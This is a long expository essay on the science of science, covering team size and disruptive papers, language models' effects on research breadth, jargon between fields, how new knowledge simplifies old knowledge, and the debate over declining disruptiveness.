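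Wu and colleagues found that papers became steadily less disruptive as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent by disruption. Large teams built on recent and popular work, while small teams more often built on older and neglected work. About two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same author and controlled for subject, so differences between the people who work in small and large teams do not fully explain it.

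They also found that larger teams combined more distant fields, as expected if specialists form teams to recover the breadth they lose as the burden of knowledge grows. But this held only up to eight or ten members. Beyond that size, combinations became less surprising, and those of the largest teams were less surprising than those of solo authors. Very large teams must therefore have some other purpose, such as running a big experiment.

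In October 2026, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) challenged the main finding. Huang and Xie point out that larger teams cite more references. A longer list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which lowers the index regardless of what the paper contributed. Among 47 million papers, the average score fell steeply as the list lengthened to about 30 references and then stayed near zero. Huang and Xie found the same pattern in randomly scrambled citation networks.

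The first of their two remedies was to delete references at random from teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size. This correction is open to doubt, because a later paper that cites both the team's paper and a deleted reference is now treated as if it cited the team's paper but not the earlier work. Teams lose the most references, so the deletions raise their disruption scores the most.

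Second, Huang and Xie replaced the index with one that applies the same formula to each reference, as if the paper had cited nothing else, and averages the results. By this measure, larger teams produced more disruptive papers in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. The new index was also better at identifying prizewinning work. Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers.

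Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They show that the new index can hardly ever classify a successful paper as developing earlier work. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, all from papers that cite both. The 900 papers that cite only the newer one bring the score to (900 − 100) ÷ 1,000, or +0.8. A reference can give a negative score only if it has more than half as many citations as the paper. Most references have few citations, so the average is positive. The paper by Davis and colleagues scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

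Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that those with several authors were still more likely than solo papers to fall in the bottom 5 percent of the old index. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas. It doesn't establish that small teams disrupt, the other half of the original title, because that would require the same comparison among the most disruptive papers. The two groups also disagree about whether the old index is related to the length of the reference list. Lin and colleagues found no consistent relation in 9.4 million articles.

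### Whether language models have changed the trends

A chatbot that can explain an unfamiliar method or write the code for it might let one person do work that used to take several. If so, scientists should have begun working on a wider range of topics after 2022, and perhaps become less dependent on colleagues.

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, July 2026) reports that scientists have begun to publish in a wider range of fields. It covers 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. The average scientist published in 2.3 of 26 broad fields in 2022 and in 2.8 in 2025, 15.6 percent above the earlier trend. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4 to 35.5 percent. Established scientists changed direction more than junior ones, and the increase was largest among authors from poorer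 countries where English is not the main language, probably because of authors in China.

Zheng and colleagues also estimated from the wording of papers how much each author had relied on a language model. Authors who seemed to use the models most worked more broadly than the rest. They had already done so before 2023, but the gap widened afterward. Zheng and colleagues conclude that exploratory researchers took up the tools sooner, and that the tools may then have reinforced their tendency to explore. They do not claim to have shown that the models caused the difference.

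Scientists' coauthors also came from more fields than the earlier trend implied, an average of 5.2 in 2025 rather than 4.4. Scientists may therefore have entered new fields through their collaborators, as mathematicians had done after 1990. Among the heaviest users of language models, however, the breadth of a scientist's papers depended less on the breadth of their coauthors, which suggests that collaboration is only part of the explanation. This link weakened further after 2022. Within teams, each author reported slightly fewer kinds of task, and coauthors' tasks overlapped less.

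In September 2026, Nee and colleagues reported no systematic break. They sampled 47,959 articles from six fields and measured the breadth of each with the formula

breadth = sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × d(i, j) over all pairs of topics

where pᵢ is the share of the article that concerns topic i. The distance d is 0 for identical topics, 1/3 for topics in the same subfield, 2/3 for topics in different subfields of one field, and 1 for topics in different fields. An article divided equally between two fields scores 0.5.

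From 2010 to 2022, teams grew by 37 percent while the breadth of articles fell slightly, by 0.014. The range of work that articles cited stayed the same or widened a little. After 2022, breadth was below the forecast in four fields and above it in two. Subfields that already used a lot of AI changed no more than others. Nee and colleagues found no clear narrowing among individual authors, whose breadth was 0.019 higher in 2019–2022 than in 2010–2014, a difference within the margin of error.

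Here teams grew by more than a third in twelve years, while individuals apparently stayed as broad as before. That fits poorly with the simplest version of the burden-of-knowledge argument, in which teams grow because individuals narrow. As with the mathematicians, each person's knowledge may have narrowed in ways that joint papers don't show. If it didn't, the teams must have grown for another reason, such as projects coming to need more kinds of expertise.

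A third result seems to contradict both of the others. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which *Nature* published in January 2026, analyzed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. It is the analysis in which scientists who used AI became research leaders earlier. A language model converted the title and abstract of each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For samples of papers with and without AI methods, Hao and colleagues then measured

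knowledge extent = the largest distance between any paper and the center of the sample

The extent was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists toward questions that already have plenty of data.

Much of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different things. Zheng and colleagues measured people, Nee and colleagues mainly measured papers, and Hao and colleagues measured collections of papers. For example, ten biologists might each write two papers a year on their own organism, then use AI to help add a third that applies image-recognition software to microscope pictures. Each biologist would now publish in two fields instead of one, but each paper would still be about one narrow subject. The ten AI papers would also resemble one another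 more than the other twenty do, so as a group they would cover less ground.

Timing explains part of the difference between the two results about people. Nee and colleagues judged authors by their publications in the five years before the sampled paper, so the measure for an author sampled in 2024 mostly reflects work from before chatbots could have affected it. Authors sampled in 2023–2025 were 0.033 broader than those sampled in 2010–2014, a statistically significant difference. When Nee and colleagues counted each author's last ten papers instead of the last five years, the increase was only 0.017 and no longer significant, so some of the apparent broadening comes from people publishing more. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who use language models produce manuscripts faster.

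The same problem probably inflates the increase that Zheng and colleagues found. Their sample included only scientists with at least three papers in a biomedical archive between 2023 and 2025 and at least three from before 2022. That rule favors people who were unusually productive in the later years, and more papers tend to span more fields. The increase remained when they controlled for the number of papers, so productivity does not explain all of it. Nee and colleagues, meanwhile, had only 1,316 authors with usable histories, too few to detect a small change reliably.

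The *Nature* article provides less evidence about language models than its date suggests, because it covers papers back to 1980 and its most common methods include older techniques such as support vector machines, which sort data into classes. Papers that used AI made up 0.75 percent of the total, so their narrower range can't have narrowed science as a whole by much. The article also compares papers with and without AI, rather than science before and after it. Papers that share a method tend to share vocabulary, which could place them closer together even if their subjects were as varied as those of other papers.

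Hao and colleagues found that papers that used AI had 1.33 fewer authors on average, a reduction of 19 percent, while teams in general kept growing. Most of the difference was in junior scientists, defined as those who had never led a project. Papers that used AI had 1.99 of them on average instead of 2.89, a reduction of 31 percent, and 3.58 established scientists instead of 4.01, a reduction of 11 percent. Junior members often supply labor, while senior members are more likely to bring expertise that the others lack. If AI caused the difference, it has so far replaced more of a team's labor than its expertise. But the projects that suit AI may have needed fewer people for lab work anyway.

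## Whether scientific fields can still understand one another, 2014 to 2026

A team of specialists can make up for what each member doesn't know only if the members understand one another, which is harder when their fields use different vocabularies. A readability score is the same for every reader, so it can't measure this difficulty. Vilhena, Foster and colleagues (2014), in *Finding Cultural Holes*, proposed a measure that depends on both the writer's field and the reader's.

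### A vocabulary as a code

Vilhena and colleagues treat the vocabulary of a field as a code. An efficient code gives common terms short signals and rare terms long ones, as Morse code uses one dot for E and four symbols for Q. In the best possible code, a term that makes up a share p of a field's writing takes −log₂ p bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. A term that makes up half of the writing takes one bit, and one that makes up an eighth takes three.

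Suppose a writer from field i addresses a reader from field j, who has only field j's code. Communication efficiency is

E = H ÷ Q

H = −[sum of pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ over all terms]

Q = −[sum of pᵢ × log₂ pⱼ over all terms]

where pᵢ and pⱼ are a term's shares of the writing in the two fields. H, the entropy, is the average number of bits per term in the writer's own code. Q, the cross-entropy, is the average number when the reader's code has to carry the same message. Q is never smaller than H, so efficiency lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 only if both fields use every term equally often.

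For example, suppose field i uses two terms equally often, while field j uses the first term 7/8 of the time and the second term 1/8 of the time. In field i's code each term takes one bit, so H is 1. In field j's code the first term takes 0.193 bits and the second takes 3. A writer from field i uses both equally, so Q is (0.193 + 3) ÷ 2, or 1.596, and efficiency is 1 ÷ 1.596, about 0.63. The loss comes from the second term, which a reader in field j rarely sees.

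If the writer and reader swap places, H is 0.544 and Q is 1, so efficiency falls to 0.54, even though the reader now comes from field i, uses both terms all the time and presumably understands them. The formula compares how often fields use terms, which is only a rough guide to whether a reader understands them.

Some later papers call this ratio a distance, which is confusing because a higher value means easier communication. In *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2019) define "jargon distance" as the entropy divided by the cross-entropy, then write that a small value means high efficiency. By that definition, two fields with identical vocabularies would be at the maximum distance of 1.

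Vilhena and colleagues applied their measure to papers in JSTOR, a digital library of scholarly journals. They grouped the papers into fields by their citations to one another, then counted the phrases in the full text. Communication efficiency fell with the distance between fields in the citation network, at a rate that differed by field. They describe the ecological sciences as "balkanized by jargon" and the social sciences as relatively integrated.

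Some biology jargon may do little harm, since a physicist can read an unfamiliar species name as a label for some insect. An unfamiliar name for an unfamiliar concept is a bigger obstacle, but the formula weights both equally if they are equally rare.

### Familiar words with other meanings

The formula also misses words that two fields use equally often but with different meanings. "Kernel", for example, means the core of an operating system to a programmer and a grain to an agronomist. In *Words as Gatekeepers*, Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022) looked for both specialized words and specialized meanings in 12 million abstracts from 2000 to 2019 across 293 subfields.

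They found specialized words, such as immunologists' "treg" for a regulatory T cell, by comparing how common each word is in a subfield with how common it is overall. They found specialized meanings by having a language model suggest replacements for a word in each of up to 1,000 contexts. The model seldom suggests replacements for "bass" the fish alongside replacements for "bass" in music, so each group of words it suggests together indicates a separate meaning.

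Lucy and colleagues found that "root" means different things in dentistry and horticulture, as does "power" in electrical engineering and combinatorics. "Bias" has distinct meanings in statistics, optoelectronics, cognitive psychology and climatology. Chemists who study the shapes of molecules use "attack" to mean the addition of atoms during a reaction.

The biological sciences used very distinctive words, in line with the JSTOR study. Mathematics, computing, physics and economics more often gave common words a special meaning. Subfields that scored high on one kind of jargon were no more likely to score high on the other. Specialized meanings may cause more misunderstanding, because a reader who knows to look up "treg" may not notice that "power" has a technical meaning.

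Most fields used less jargon in general journals such as *Nature* than in specialist ones, but medicine and physics were exceptions. Lucy and colleagues suggest that researchers in the biological and physical sciences have had less need to adapt because their fields have long dominated the general journals.

They also measured each paper's interdisciplinary impact from the citations it received within five years. They multiplied three quantities: the share of all subfields that cited the paper, how evenly the citations were spread among those subfields, and how different the subfields were from one another. Papers whose abstracts had more specialized words had lower interdisciplinary impact in all 19 broad fields, and papers whose abstracts had more specialized meanings had lower impact in 13.

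Using more specialized words was associated with more total citations in six fields, including mathematics and physics, and with fewer in nine. A mathematician who writes in specialized terms therefore tends to receive more citations than average, but from a narrower range of subfields.

Narrow questions, rather than jargon, may be what keeps outsiders from reading some papers. A paper on a narrow question needs specialized terms, and would interest few people in other fields however it was written. Lucy and colleagues controlled for abstract length, the number of authors and references, and how often papers in the same journal are cited, but not for how general the question was. They describe their results as associations.

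### Four measures of the distance between fields

Several studies have examined whether fields are drifting apart. *Shorter Distances between Papers over Time are Due to More Cross-Field References* (Varga, 2019) and *Knowledge Consilience* (Nick Zhang, 2023) both use citations. *Using text analysis to quantify the similarity and evolution of scientific disciplines* (Dias, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) compares the words in titles and abstracts. *The conservative turn in science* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classifies citations by whether the citing and cited papers share a subfield.

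| Study | Years | What it measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varga | 1950–2018 | Average steps between two papers through shared references | From 5.33 to 3.18 |
| Varga | 1950–2018 | Share of citations that stay in the same subdiscipline | From 29.8% to 18.3% |
| Dias and colleagues | 1991–2014 | Difference in word frequencies between disciplines | None on average |
| Nick Zhang | 1955–2020 | How rarely papers cite both of two broad fields, relative to the fields' size | Most fields moved apart, but the closest stayed close |
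| Zhang and colleagues | 1960–2025 | Share of citations between papers with no subfield in common | From 50–60% to 20–30% |

In Varga's study, two papers from the same year are one step apart if they cite the same earlier work. If paper A shares a reference with B, and B shares a different one with C, A and C are two steps apart. Reference lists grew from 11 entries to 35 over the period, which by itself shortens these paths. But the distances also fell relative to random networks with the same numbers of citations, so longer lists don't explain the whole change.

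Highly cited papers account for some of the closeness in citation networks. When Varga deleted the most cited 0.5 percent of papers, the average distance rose by 6 percent in the 1950 network and 20 percent in the 2018 network. A cancer researcher and an astronomer can be one step apart because both cite the same article on a statistical test, even if neither could follow the other's work.

Papers also remained as clustered as before. Varga suggests that research between two disciplines tends to become a field with its own boundaries. Bioinformatics, for instance, connects biology with computer science, but a field biologist may find it as hard to read as any other branch of computing.

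Nick Zhang's measure can rise while cross-field citation grows, because it adjusts for the size of the fields:

distance = (log A − log C) ÷ (log N − log B)

Here A and B are the numbers of papers that cite each field (A is the larger), C is the number that cite both, and N is the number of papers in all of science. Suppose 1,000 papers cite each field, 100 cite both, and science has 100,000 papers. The distance is (3 − 2) ÷ (5 − 3), or 0.5. If the number citing both then grows fivefold to 500 while the other numbers grow tenfold, the distance becomes (4 − 2.7) ÷ (6 − 4), or 0.65. By this measure the fields have moved apart, even though five times as many papers cite both. Varga's paths would probably have become shorter, because a single shared reference can join two papers.

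The two studies also divide science differently. Nick Zhang compared 19 broad fields, while Varga used much smaller subdisciplines, so a citation can cross subdisciplines but stay within one broad field. Varga notes that the new ties have probably formed mostly between subdisciplines that were already close. Not all broad fields have drifted apart, however. Engineering began to move toward biology around 2000, and mathematics and computer science followed around 2010.

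Dias and colleagues used the text of almost 20 million papers to measure the distance between the vocabularies of different disciplines. A distance of 0 means that two disciplines use words with the same frequencies, and 1 means that they have no words in common. The average distance changed by −0.00025 a year, which is not distinguishable from zero. They conclude that convergence and divergence are in balance. After 2000, for example, the language of physics moved closer to that of biology and computer science and away from that of electrical engineering. Computer science became more similar to other disciplines in general, while psychology became less similar.

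This result is weak evidence about technical terms. The formula squares the frequency of each word, which makes it statistically reliable, but a word one hundredth as common as another counts only one ten-thousandth as much. Specialists in two disciplines could each coin thousands of rare terms without much changing the measured distance between the disciplines.

### Citing without understanding

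Zhang and colleagues help explain how citation between fields could grow without fields becoming more alike. They assigned each of 56 million papers to one, two or three subfields. A paper in ecology and statistics that cites one in genetics and statistics crosses a boundary, but its authors probably already know some of the cited paper's vocabulary. The share of citations between papers with partly overlapping subfields rose from 20–40 percent in 1960 to 50–60 percent, while citations between papers with no subfields in common became rarer. Some of the shift could be an artifact if recent papers carry more subfield labels than old ones, because papers with more labels are more likely to overlap.

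They also found that in 1960, about half of the pairs of subfields from different domains, such as the physical and social sciences, had no paper connecting them. By the end of the period, nearly all pairs were connected, but the average connection had barely grown stronger.

Scientists can cite a paper without understanding it. A medical researcher can cite the article that introduced a statistical test and run the test in a software package without ever following the proof. Lucy and colleagues point out that citations range from a brief mention of background to the core motivation for a study. Scientists can also understand work in a neighboring field without having reason to cite it. Citation paths can therefore shorten whether understanding improves, worsens or stays the same.

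Citations and language also give partly different measures of how close two pieces of research are. When Dias and colleagues ranked pairs of specialties by each measure, the correlation between the rankings was 0.57. *Mapping the Web of Science* (2026) compared 100,000 pairs of individual papers and found a weaker correlation between distance in text and distance in citations, 0.46 or 0.34 depending on the language model used to convert the text into positions.

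The choice of model matters for other results too. Treny Ortega (2026) mapped 500,000 papers with ten embedding models in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* The arrangement of the 26 disciplines was broadly similar across models. But two models shared, on average, only eight of the 25 papers closest to a given paper, and which discipline's papers were more spread out could depend on the model. This is a reason for caution about findings based on a single model, such as Hao and colleagues' finding that papers using AI cover a narrower range.

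Trends among journals also differ by field. *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings* (2025) reports that disciplinary boundaries have become more pronounced among journals in the physical, health and social sciences, while life science journals have increasingly blended with those of other disciplines.

### One method in three subfields

Groups of scientists that use the same method have a practical reason to read each other's work. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (Pugh, Crossley and Hamis, November 2026) examines one such case. Agent-based models simulate individual cells, animals or people that follow simple rules, so that researchers can see how the whole population behaves. Ecologists, epidemiologists and cancer researchers all build them, using largely the same mathematics.

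Pugh and colleagues found 22,936 articles on these models and used a language model to sort them by subject. They then counted how many citations stayed within each subfield and compared this with the number expected if subjects were assigned at random among articles from the same year.

| Subfield | Citations that stay in the subfield | Expected at random | Authors who also published in one of the other two |
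|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | 83% | 58–65% | 12% |
| Epidemiology | 81% | 12–16% | 21% |
| Oncology | 69% | 2–5% | 28% |

The figure for ecology is the highest but also the least surprising, because half of the biology articles were about ecology. Oncologists stayed within their subfield far more than expected given its small size.

The subfields use different names for the same method. Most ecologists write "individual-based model", while oncologists and people outside biology write "agent-based model". Epidemiologists preferred the ecologists' term until about 2010 and then switched, though the method had not changed. By 2024, 87 percent of their articles used only "agent-based model". Someone who searches for only one name will miss much of the relevant work.

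These figures probably understate how much the subfields share. Pugh and colleagues counted only citations between biology articles, so they would have missed citations to a general paper on how to build the models, even if all three groups relied on it. Ecologists also have good reasons to cite other ecologists, since someone writing about wolves needs earlier findings about wolves. And the study gives totals for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether the subfields have become more isolated.

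### Scientists as readers

Experiments that test whether working scientists understand papers from neighboring fields are much rarer than studies of citations. Some scientists doubt their own ability to understand work outside their specialty. Astrobiology, for example, draws on biology, astronomy, geology and chemistry. *AbGradCon 2021* (2022), a report on a conference in the field, describes how several abstract reviewers worried that they couldn't judge abstracts from other specialties, even though applicants had been told to make them as understandable as possible to outsiders.

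*Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports a small pilot study that comes closest to a direct comparison of near and distant fields. Ten computer scientists, who worked on language processing or on how people use computers, each read one abstract from a nearby field (linguistics or psychology) and one from medicine. They saw each abstract in its original form and in a version that a language model had adapted to their background. Nine preferred the adapted version of the medical abstract, but only five preferred the adapted version of the abstract from the nearby field. They mostly wanted extra explanation where they didn't know a term.

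Guo and colleagues then asked 11 computer science graduates to rate their familiarity with 956 terms from 100 abstracts in other fields. Chemistry terms were the least familiar and art terms the most familiar. Computer scientists often look up these abstracts, so randomly selected ones would probably have been harder.

The familiarity ratings were a reasonable, though imperfect, guide to understanding. When Guo and colleagues asked the raters to define a sample of the terms without looking anything up, 81 percent of the answers matched the ratings. Impressions of a whole abstract may be less reliable. In the experiment by Ryba and colleagues, students rated abstracts on populist politics as harder to read than abstracts on social anxiety, yet their odds of answering questions correctly were 1.8 times as high for the politics abstracts. The questions differed between topics, so those on politics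 may have been easier.

The 11 computer scientists also differed in which terms they found familiar. They were unanimous on only 19 percent of the terms and split about evenly on 15 percent, most often over terms from mathematics and engineering. Communication efficiency assigns everyone in a field the same code, so it can't capture these differences. A team that includes a computer scientist who knows the terms may have little trouble with a paper that most of the field would find obscure.

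## Whether new knowledge simplifies old knowledge

Scientists can use work from other fields, and much of the older work in their own, without being able to follow it. A newcomer's training therefore need not grow as fast as the stock of knowledge, and might not grow at all.

Simplification can happen in several ways. One theory can imply thousands of facts that people once had to learn separately. Textbooks condense papers, and tools let people use methods they don't understand. Some knowledge goes out of use, as skill with a slide rule did.

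In 2005, Jones let δ, the exponent that links depth to productivity, have any sign, which allows for the possibility that new knowledge simplifies old knowledge. If δ is zero, discoveries accumulate but the distance to the frontier stays the same. If it is negative, each advance makes the frontier easier to reach, which he likened to the paradigm shifts in Kuhn's account of science. Examples of simplification are easy to find, but they don't establish the sign of δ, which depends on whether discoveries remove more from a newcomer's training than they add.

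### Calculus and Maxwell's equations

In the third century BC, Archimedes found the area of a segment of a parabola with an argument made for that one curve. In the first half of the seventeenth century, Bonaventura Cavalieri was still working out the areas under y = x², y = x³ and so on one power at a time, up to the ninth. Calculus replaced these separate arguments with a single rule, which gives the area under y = xⁿ between 0 and 1 as 1/(n + 1). The area is 1/3 for x² and 1/10 for x⁹, and the rule also works for powers that Cavalieri never reached.

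Calculus, which only a handful of people in Europe understood in 1690, now takes a teenager about a year to learn. France put it into its secondary schools in 1902, and American high schools began offering Advanced Placement courses in it in the 1950s.

But mathematicians don't seem to reach the frontier any sooner. Brendel and Schweitzer found that the age at which mathematicians first publish in leading journals has risen. Students spend the time saved on calculus learning the subjects that later mathematicians built on it. Nineteenth-century mathematicians also decided that the original reasoning behind calculus was not rigorous enough, so mathematics students now learn it twice, first as a method and then with proofs.

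Electromagnetism became shorter mainly through better notation. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory in twenty equations with twenty unknowns, most of them written separately for each direction in space. In the 1880s Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English telegraph engineer, reduced the core of the theory to four equations by using vectors, quantities that have both a size and a direction. One of the four relates an electric field E to a changing magnetic field B. Written out by direction, it takes three lines:

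∂E_z/∂y − ∂E_y/∂z = −∂B_x/∂t

∂E_x/∂z − ∂E_z/∂x = −∂B_y/∂t

∂E_y/∂x − ∂E_x/∂y = −∂B_z/∂t

In vector form it takes one:

∇ × E = −∂B/∂t

The drop from Maxwell's twenty equations to Heaviside's four overstates the simplification. The four become eight when written separately for each direction in space, and Maxwell's twenty included Ohm's law, which engineers still learn separately. Heaviside also removed the potentials, auxiliary quantities from which the fields can be calculated, but physicists needed them again for quantum mechanics.

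Students must also learn vector calculus before they can use the short version. They learn it once and can use it again in fluid mechanics and the theory of gravity, so it saves the most effort for people who learn several areas. Good notation therefore makes it easier to keep a broad range of knowledge, as well as quicker to reach the frontier of any one field.

### An essay against the burden of knowledge

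The economics researcher Maxwell Tabarrok makes the fullest case for the objection in *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He grants that a growing burden would neatly explain why researchers are older and their teams larger. His first argument is that knowledge often fails to accumulate, and his favorite example is astronomy. Ptolemy's system put the Earth at the center and explained the backward motions of the planets with epicycles, small circles moving around larger ones. By the fifteenth century, Tabarrok writes, it took a lifetime to learn the system and gather enough measurements to improve it. After Copernicus put the Sun at the center, astronomers no longer needed that knowledge to advance the field.

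The history of astronomy supports Tabarrok's argument less than this suggests. Copernicus kept epicycles. Kepler eliminated them only after years of work on Tycho Brahe's observations, and he first tried to fit the orbit of Mars with a circle and a device of Ptolemy's. People who replace a theory usually have to master it, if only to show that theirs is better, so the people who save time are mostly their students. New theories also rarely replace old ones completely. Tabarrok lists the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's as another example, but physics students still learn Newton first and relativity afterward. A better example would have been the young physicists of the 1920s, some of whom made great discoveries without mastering the old physics.

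Tabarrok argues next that specialization need not slow innovation, because specialists can trade. A software entrepreneur can buy a laptop without learning the science behind it, and a biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one. But he is mainly concerned with the drawbacks of working in larger groups, which play no part in Jones's model. In that model, growth slows because narrower experts have less knowledge to build on, and buying a laptop doesn't give them the knowledge they lack. Trade is also limited to knowledge that someone has already built into a product. Nobody sold what Federico Faggin knew about turning the microprocessor's architecture into a working chip, so Intel had to hire him.

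The essay's last argument is that decaying institutions could produce the same trends. Grant reviewers may favor a fixed, aging group of colleagues, cautious funders may prefer laborious work with predictable results, and universities may add hurdles as more people apply. Some of this is probably true of medical research, where scientists now wait until their forties for a first major grant. But this explanation fits other evidence poorly. Jones found that inventors were older at their first patent in every category of patent owner, including companies, which don't depend on academic reviewers. Institutional decay also wouldn't explain why the release of Soviet mathematics enlarged teams most in the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest.

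Tabarrok concludes that the burden of knowledge is unlikely to explain much of the gap between rising research spending and flat productivity growth. He doesn't estimate how much it does explain, and no estimate can be derived from his examples.

Jones answers the general objection by pointing out that training has grown longer and expertise narrower. If simplification had kept pace with discovery, he argues, inventors should have become broader. But two other causes could together produce the same pattern. For instance, slow degree programs could lengthen training while rewards for expertise in one subfield encourage people to specialize.

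Jones thought the burden of knowledge might not keep growing. He wrote that a future scientific revolution could "reset and simplify" knowledge, and that better teaching could offset its growth, although there are probably physiological limits to how fast people can learn. If better teaching can do this, curricula and teachers' pay would matter for economic growth.

### Whether the easy discoveries came first

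Progress could also slow because scientists make the easier discoveries first, which economists call "fishing out". *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, argues that ideas naturally get harder to find, so further stagnation should be expected by default and can be explained without any failing of modern culture.

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (this is Charles Jones, a different economist). They split growth into two parts:

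growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

For decades, chipmakers doubled the density of computer chips about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. By this measure, research productivity halved about once a decade. Bloom and colleagues also found sharp declines in other industries, products and firms.

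The result depends on treating a constant percentage gain as a constant output of ideas. Each doubling adds as many transistors to a chip as it already had, so if output were counted in transistors added, researchers would have become far more productive. The percentage gain is the right measure for working out how much research it takes to keep an economy growing at a steady rate, but it is less clearly a measure of how hard it is to have an idea.

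Even on that measure, Bloom and colleagues' figures are as consistent with a burden of knowledge as with a shortage of ideas. Ideas can also become harder to find without growth slowing. The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts the finding but points out that people also get better at finding ideas, and that growth has sped up over the long run of history.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues dispute the decline itself. They found that US firms' patents per unit of research input rose over 45 years. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this link stayed fairly steady. The decline was in the growth that remained after they accounted for patents.

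If patents are a fair count of ideas, there is less for the burden of knowledge and fishing out to explain. Firms may have started to patent smaller ideas, although the steady link with productivity is evidence against that. The finding also seems to conflict with the fall in patents per American research worker that Jones discussed in 2005. Some of the conflict may arise because the finding measures patents against firms' research inputs, while the earlier figure measures them against a national count of research workers.

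### The dispute over disruptive papers

A shortage of easy discoveries and a failure to simplify should both make new work less likely to displace old work. The disruption index is meant to detect this from citations. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it superseded rival models such as Linus Pauling's triple helix. Kohn and Sham's Nobel-winning 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because later authors also cite the theorems it used.

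Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, calculated the index for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average for patents fell similarly after 1980. *Nature* published a later version in 2023, which received press coverage around the world.

The number of highly disruptive papers published each year hardly changed while the total number of papers grew enormously. Taken at face value, this means scientists displace old work about as often as before but add new work much faster, which would make the burden of knowledge grow despite simplification.

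Park and colleagues argue that a shortage of easy discoveries is an unlikely cause, because different fields would hardly run short at the same time. But a change in how databases record citations could also affect every field at once. When they tested the burden of knowledge directly, growth in a field's stock of knowledge was associated with more disruptive papers but less disruptive patents. They also found that titles had become less varied, with fewer different words relative to the total. But that ratio tends to fall whenever the number of titles rises, because common words repeat.

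*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced most of the decline to database entries with no recorded references. No later paper can be counted as citing both such an entry and its references, so the entry gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as any paper cites it. For example, if these entries shrink from 30 percent of a database to 3 percent while all other papers keep an average score of 0.02, the overall average falls from 0.31 to 0.05.

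A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from the charts in the *Nature* article, but the article's averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. For patents, it shrank substantially. They then checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents listed without references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had them.

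In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the critics had taken those 100 papers from SciSciNet, a free database with poorer records than the one used in the original study. Of the 48 papers that appear in both databases, 45 had references listed in the one used in the original study. A fifth of the critics' full sample consisted of items that were not research, including obituaries, Dr. Seuss books and 456 *For Dummies* guides.

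Even with the critics' own control for missing references, the average score of papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. That is a large fall for this index, but only about a fifth of the falls first reported. The comparison with those earlier figures is rough, because the regression also removes the effects of longer reference lists and larger teams.

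*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. The critique's title now claims only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still announced that almost the entire decline disappears. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, added that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, counts more than 100 studies that have found a decline, including some that do not rely on citation data.

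Other critics object to the index or to the patent records. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that average scores can be expected to fall as the literature grows and papers cite more sources. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn’t slowing after all*, their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, found that many patent citations were missing from the original data. Petersen and colleagues report that, with those citations restored, disruption rose in several areas of technology. A modest decline among papers seems likely, but the index is too sensitive to record-keeping to show how much less often scientists displace old knowledge.

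### Telling the two accounts apart

In Jones's model, a burden of knowledge and a shortage of ideas can slow growth equally while changing inventors' careers in opposite ways. Two economies with the same illustrative values as before for crowding, breadth, education and population show this. In the first, δ is 2 and χ is 0.5, so the amount to learn grows quickly but existing technology still helps inventors. In the second, δ is 0 and χ is −0.5, so the amount to learn never grows but the best ideas are running out. Productivity and spending on education grow by half a percent a year in both economies. But each inventor's breadth halves in about 139 years in the first economy and teams grow, while in the second it doubles in the same time and teams shrink.

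Mathematicians' careers narrowed before 1990, and teams grew almost everywhere. Both trends therefore support the view that the burden of knowledge is growing, possibly alongside a shortage of ideas.

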